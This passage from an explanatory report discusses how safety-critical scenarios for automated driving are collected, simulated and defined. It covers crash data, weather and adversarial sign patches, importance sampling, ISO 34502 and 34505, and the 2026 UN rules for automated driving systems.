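Waymo probably has some of the missing data. It uses its cars' sensor readings to estimate how much each collision changed a vehicle's speed, and reports that the change was below 1 mile per hour in 41% of its crashes. Publishing the movements behind these estimates would help other researchers more than crash counts from another few million miles. Naturalistic studies such as SHRP 2 record motion before a crash, but they study human drivers, so they don't show how an ADS drives and fails.

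### Weather and deliberate attacks

Static cases in Li and colleagues' sense are easier to collect than crashes. A team that wants images of snow can wait for winter or drive somewhere colder, and it doesn't need a near-collision to record them. For example, the dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) includes bad weather among its thousand nine-second scenarios. Engineers can also add simulated weather to images they already have.

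The combination of bad weather and dangerous traffic is much rarer than either one. If a car drives in fog for 1% of its miles and meets a pedestrian who steps out dangerously once every 100,000 miles, the two would coincide about once every 10 million miles, assuming they are independent. Developers can therefore collect data for testing the detector by waiting for fog, but the dangerous encounters needed to test the whole car in fog are too rare to collect this way. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (Song, Hu and colleagues) finds that existing datasets cover common conflicts on motorways and in cities fairly well, but contain too few rural hazards and combined environmental conditions.

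Researchers cannot collect most adversarial inputs by waiting for them to occur, so they have to make the altered signs and patches themselves, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did with printed stop signs. They can produce as many examples as they want and know exactly what they changed, but the collection contains only attacks that someone has already thought of.

Ordinary crash records sometimes include hostile driving. In one of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, backed into it after it stopped, then pulled forward and backed into it again. Waymo's cars could record this attack because the attacker used a vehicle and made contact. A patch that hid a sign without causing a crash would probably not lead to a crash report.

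### What the substitutes lose

Collecting synthetic data puts no one in danger, and the measurements are exact. DeepAccident, the simulated dataset Gamerdinger and colleagues used, has 690 scenarios and about 57,000 frames. Its crashes are modeled on types found in American crash reports. In each scenario, four vehicles carry sensors, and the simulator provides every object's position, size, direction and relative speed.

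DeepAccident lacks evidence of how people really move before a crash. Crash reports rarely include measured paths, so the simulated ones must be at least partly invented. Gamerdinger and colleagues count 1,920 scenarios in the collection, but they count each of 480 scenarios four times, once for each sensor vehicle. The extra views help to train a detector, but they don't make the crashes more varied.

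Dashcam videos show real crashes and the mistakes that led to them, but a single ordinary camera doesn't measure distance. Song, Hu and colleagues describe AccNet, a program for anticipating accidents that has to estimate depth from one camera before it can analyse possible collisions in three dimensions. Errors in the depth estimate cause errors in the calculated gap and speed. People also tend to save videos of dramatic events, so a dashcam collection can't show how often an event happens.

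Altered images cost little to produce and keep the labels of the originals, since adding rain to a photograph doesn't move the cars in it. But they don't capture other effects of weather, such as longer braking distances and slower traffic. Different programs for adding the same weather can also affect a detector very differently, as Lambertenghi and colleagues found with fog and snow.

Accelerated testing tries to recover the frequencies that the other substitutes lose. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treats the safety of an ADS as a probability to estimate:

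p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ).

Here X is a traffic situation, P₀ describes how often each situation occurs in normal traffic, f measures how safely a situation turned out, and γ is the limit below which it counts as dangerous. Simulating normal traffic produces very few dangerous situations. Importance sampling, a common solution, simulates dangerous situations more often and then gives each one less weight.

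Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one normal simulation in a million. The tester makes it occur in one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as often, and so counts each crash it causes as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulations contain 100 cut-ins and the car crashes in 30 of them, the estimated crash rate is (30 / 10,000) / 10,000, or 3 per 10 million simulations. Normal simulation would need over 3 million runs to produce one such crash on average.

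This works well in situations with few variables. In longer encounters with many road users, the tester has to multiply many weights, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the result. Liu and Feng say that most methods of this kind therefore handle only short scenarios with a few moving objects.

Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning, the method behind the D2RL platform in Li and colleagues' comparison. The software that controls the surrounding vehicles normally learns from complete drives. Their method removes the moments that aren't safety-critical and joins the rest together, so the software learns only from those that remain. They reported evaluating automated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as with normal simulated traffic.

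Accelerated testing speeds up the calculation of a crash rate but adds no evidence about how people drive. If the traffic model makes dangerous cut-ins half as common as they are in real traffic, the calculated crash rate will still be wrong. Sarkar and Czarnecki tried to improve the traffic model by modelling drivers with imperfect judgement, which let them estimate how likely rare behaviour is. Such a model can include behaviour that is absent from the recordings, but checking its estimates requires the missing data on rare behaviour.

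### A circle between collecting and defining

Engineers need a definition before they can search for critical cases, but they can't test that definition without some critical cases to try it on. Gamerdinger and colleagues met this problem when one of their two labelling methods relied on the same criticality measures they wanted to test. Dense reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, since someone must decide which moments are critical before the software can remove the rest.

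The rule used to select rare cases can fill a collection with ordinary driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* ranks types of driving by how often they occur in an existing dataset and sets the cut-off at 80% of the total. Since 88% of the scenarios take place in daylight, all night driving counts as long-tail. A team that tested its own definition on this collection might conclude that the definition misses many rare cases, when it has only excluded uneventful night trips.

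A rule for selecting cases can also exclude serious ones. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane of a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, as Understanding AI reports. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and all crashes on motorways. Leaving out untouched vehicles is fair when comparing crash rates, because police data on human drivers don't count them either. But an engineer who used the same rule to collect dangerous scenarios would miss this crash, which the automated car helped to cause.

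Engineers can partly avoid this circularity by checking a random sample of the clips their search rejected. In the earlier example, the detector misses 3 critical clips among the roughly 990,000 it doesn't flag. A reviewer would have to watch about 330,000 clips, or more than 1,800 hours of video, to expect to find one. If the detector missed half of the critical clips, that would fall to about 37 hours. A random sample can therefore expose a very poor search in a reasonable time, but confirming a good one is rarely practical. The check also relies on the reviewer to recognise critical clips, so it tests the software more than the definition.

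Crashes are a better check on a definition because people can recognise an impact without agreeing on what "critical" means. Researchers could fix a definition in advance and see how many later crashes it would have flagged. For automated driving systems, however, they would have only a few hundred serious crashes to check. In most of those that Understanding AI reviewed, someone else drove into the automated car.

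## Why no definition has become standard

Researchers would still have to adopt a definition even if they had more crash data to test it against. In November 2022, ISO published a definition of a critical scenario as one that includes at least one risk factor. More than two years later, Li and colleagues wrote that no clear definition of a safety-critical scenario existed. In 2026, Gamerdinger and colleagues wrote that criticality had no standardised definition. At least one definition has therefore been published, but researchers may not share one.

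### What the papers cite

Li and colleagues list 82 references and Gamerdinger and colleagues list 31, and none is an ISO document. They may not have known about the ISO definition, or they may have found it unsuitable.

The omission matters more for Li and colleagues, because they write about scenarios, which ISO's definition covers. Gamerdinger and colleagues' complaint would stand even if they had cited ISO, because they classify individual objects, which the definition doesn't cover. If a motorway scenario contains fog and twelve other vehicles, the fog is enough to make the scenario critical under ISO's definition, but the definition can't be used to determine which of the twelve the car must detect.

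Ignorance of ISO's work can't be the whole explanation. *Safety2Drive*, which has the same first author, draws on ISO 34504, a standard from the same series, but still uses "safety-critical" in its own way.

Cost is also a weak explanation. ISO sells its standards, but the free preview of ISO 34502 includes the definitions of critical scenario, hazardous scenario and risk factor.

Timing probably matters more, because by November 2022 researchers had been using the term for years, and Zhang and colleagues had found several definitions of it in 2021. Li and colleagues took much of their approach from Ding and colleagues' survey and from SafeBench, which both first appeared in 2022. Researchers who build on such papers tend to use their terms. But two reference lists are a tiny sample, and showing how often researchers overlook ISO's definition would require counting citations across many papers.

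### The scope of the ISO documents

ISO 34502 applies to limited-access highways, such as motorways, which vehicles can enter and leave only at certain points. It does not address misuse, the interface between people and the system, or cybersecurity.

Much of what researchers call safety-critical therefore falls outside the scope of ISO 34502. At least four of the eight pre-crash situations that Li and colleagues tested do, because they need a junction: red-light running, unprotected left turns, right turns and obstacles met while turning. The standard also excludes a pedestrian stepping into a city street, and a misleading patch on a stop sign, because that is a cybersecurity matter. A Level 3 car's takeover warning that the driver doesn't understand is an interface problem, which the standard leaves out too.

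These limits are a good reason not to adopt the whole framework for testing city driving or attacks. They are a weaker reason to reject the definition, because its wording doesn't mention motorways, and low sun makes harm more likely on a city street too. ISO 34505 also reuses the definition by adopting the terms of ISO 34502, and it applies to every ADS at Level 3 or above, with no restriction to motorways.

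ISO leaves others free to use different vocabulary. Its standards are voluntary, and it introduces the terms in 34502 "for the purposes of this document". In the introduction to its vocabulary standard, 34501, ISO warns that some terms "might not be identical with those in other documents", because it chose its definitions for describing test scenarios, while other standards may focus on safety or something else. ISO's own publications, such as 34502 and the 2018 report on naturalistic driving, differ in this way.

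### What ISO 34505 adds

In June 2025, after Li and colleagues had submitted their paper, ISO published ISO 34505, which covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. It adds a scale that the 2022 definition lacks. This scale, "prospective scenario criticality", reflects the number of risk factors in a scenario and the weight of each, so an engineer can now score a high-speed cut-in higher than light drizzle.

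The ranking still depends on the weights. One invented version of the weighted sum that ISO suggests is

score = v / 10 − w t,

where v is the relative speed in km/h, t is the time to collision in seconds and w is the weight given to time. The minus sign is necessary because a shorter time means more danger. Suppose one scenario has a collision expected in 1 second at 10 km/h, and another has one expected in 3 seconds at 60 km/h.

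| Weight w | Score: 1 s, 10 km/h | Score: 3 s, 60 km/h | More critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | The faster collision |
| 3 | −2 | −3 | The sooner collision |

ISO's definition doesn't specify the weights or the score at which a scenario becomes critical, so two teams could both follow it and rank the same scenarios in opposite orders.

The standard is more useful for separating criticality from complexity and exposure. Scenario complexity reflects how many factors, such as extra lanes, bad weather and other vehicles, increase the possible combinations of parameters. Scenario exposure reflects how likely a scenario is to occur. A broken-down lorry just beyond the crest of a hill is highly critical, but simple and probably rare. Dense traffic in the rain is complex and common, and may be only mildly critical if everyone drives slowly. Researchers who call a scenario "safety-critical"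 because it is rare or complicated could refer to its exposure or complexity instead.

ISO 34505 also separates the criticality estimate made before a test from the test result. Engineers may use what they know about the ADS to make the estimate, but they don't have to, because the real safety assessment comes after the test. This gives the failure view a limited role. A crash in the test is evidence about the system, but the result doesn't change the scenario's earlier score.

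### Different users need different sets

People probably disagree on a definition because they use critical scenarios for different purposes, and a definition that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

| User | Suitable definition | What would go wrong with another definition |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator who writes an approval test | Conditions and events fixed before the test | If "critical" meant whatever the system fails, no system could pass |
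| Engineer who searches recordings | A measure such as time-to-collision, with a limit | If any risk factor counted, nearly every recording would match |
| Developer who runs a test generator | A failure by the current system | If any risk factor counted, the generator could succeed by adding drizzle |

This explanation has the most support, because definitions differ even within organisations that know the field well. ISO has one definition for people who label recordings and another for people who design tests.

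The European Commission also uses near misses for monitoring and lists of scenarios for approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Commission has proposed indicators for monitoring automated vehicles already on the road, including near misses and risky behaviour. The Commission tested some of these on recordings of human drivers from SHRP 2. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883 (1 would be perfect), and time-to-collision reached 0.832. Such indicators suit monitoring because they can be calculated from driving records alone. An approval authority needs scenarios because it has to choose tests before the vehicle has a record on the road.

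However, different needs don't explain why everyone uses the same name. The three users in the table could instead speak of risk scenarios, near misses and failures. Habit is a likely reason, and "safety-critical" also lets a writer call a scenario important without saying why. But this is a guess, and the papers discussed here offer no direct evidence for it.

### What regulators do instead

Regulators have both listed scenarios and required manufacturers to justify their own tests. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has an annex of about 20 pages with guidance on "traffic disturbance critical scenarios". A list is practical there because the regulation covers one narrow driving task. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, reported that the UN group working on broader rules also planned a catalogue of scenarios for validating each safety requirement.

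On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for ADSs. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries passed identical rules in two votes, one under each of two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that each country in the 1998 agreement decides how much of the regulation to put into national law, and may decline to adopt it if it explains why.

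The secretary of the UN working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. (WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, but the secretary's estimate is probably more reliable.)

Under the new rules, an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must present a safety case that uses simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and contrasts it with a single performance metric that every vehicle would have to meet. Under this approach, manufacturers are left to justify much of their own choice of scenarios.

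The breadth of the rules helps explain this choice. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". A city shuttle and a motorway lorry face different dangers, so a single list for both would contain many tests irrelevant to one of them.

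The UN rules still use the word "critical". GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* mentions performance in "nominal, critical, and failure situations". An earlier working draft of the EU rules, from the European Commission (2021), used the same three classes. A computer fault that steers a car off an empty road can be hazardous in ISO's terms without being critical, and in this grouping it would presumably be a failure situation. But the class names don't settle which close encounters count as critical.

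A safety case doesn't solve the definition problem either. Suppose one manufacturer tests only encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds, while another tests every kind of encounter in glare and rain. Both may call their sets critical, and the approval authority has to decide whether each is broad enough. It can ask for more tests, but another authority might accept the same set.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, GlobalAutoRegs reports. At the same meeting, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. A separate series of workshops on implementation began on 15 October.

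The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it amended in March 2026. They combine a list of scenarios with a method for finding more. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) describes the main elements of the EU rules and the UN's work:

- coverage of as many reasonably foreseeable situations as possible
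- methods for generating scenarios
- lessons from vehicles in service
- a limited number of "essential" scenarios

The scenarios in the EU list mainly involve the ego vehicle and one other road user whose action could lead to a collision, according to the French document *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*. The French list therefore adds vehicles that hide other road users or block the intended manoeuvre. For example, a scenario with a pedestrian behind a parked van needs at least three participants: the car, the van and the pedestrian.

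China is preparing a mandatory national standard with standardised test scenarios. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) says the standard will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems to the global rules. Standardised scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but developers may tune their systems to pass them, as Riedmaier and colleagues warned.

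### The case for doing without a single definition

If regulators can approve vehicles without agreeing on one definition, researchers may not need one either. They could instead state the criterion, the threshold and the system tested each time they use the term, so that readers know what was counted. For example, a team might write that it counts an encounter as critical if the time-to-collision, assuming constant course and speed, falls below 1.5 seconds while a named version of the software is driving.

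This approach suits a field where, as Westhofen and colleagues argue, the right measure depends on the task. It also avoids the risk of standardising a poor definition. If everyone had adopted time-to-collision in 1972, researchers might have paid less attention to near misses in which the predicted paths never meet.

Many misunderstandings would be prevented if papers clearly defined "safety-critical". In the earlier example of two teams testing one system, the collision rates of 20% and 0.8% look contradictory until readers learn that one team counted crashes and near misses as safety-critical and the other counted risky conditions. A stated threshold would show whether a set of 10,000 rainy scenarios consisted mostly of drizzle.

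But readers still couldn't convert one result into the other. The set based on risky conditions leaves out four of the 20 collisions, and readers can't learn anything about those four from the stated definition. To compare the results properly, the teams would have to share their scenarios so that someone could apply both definitions to all of them. Companies could follow the rule about stating definitions and still prevent this comparison by keeping their recordings private.

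Three items may also be too few. A measure such as time-to-collision depends on how the software predicts movement, and whether a scenario counts as rare depends on which recordings it is compared with. Researchers can omit such details even when they try to be precise. Gamerdinger and colleagues, for example, left unclear which labelling method they had used.

A full definition in each paper also wouldn't help people find the papers. Zhang and colleagues would still have needed their long list of search terms. Shared labels for a few distinct kinds of scenario would help more, and they wouldn't require everyone to agree on which kind to call "safety-critical".

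Regulators need more than disclosure of a manufacturer's definition. If a manufacturer discloses that it defines a critical scenario as one with a time-to-collision below half a second, the regulator knows exactly what the tests cover but still has to decide whether that coverage is enough.
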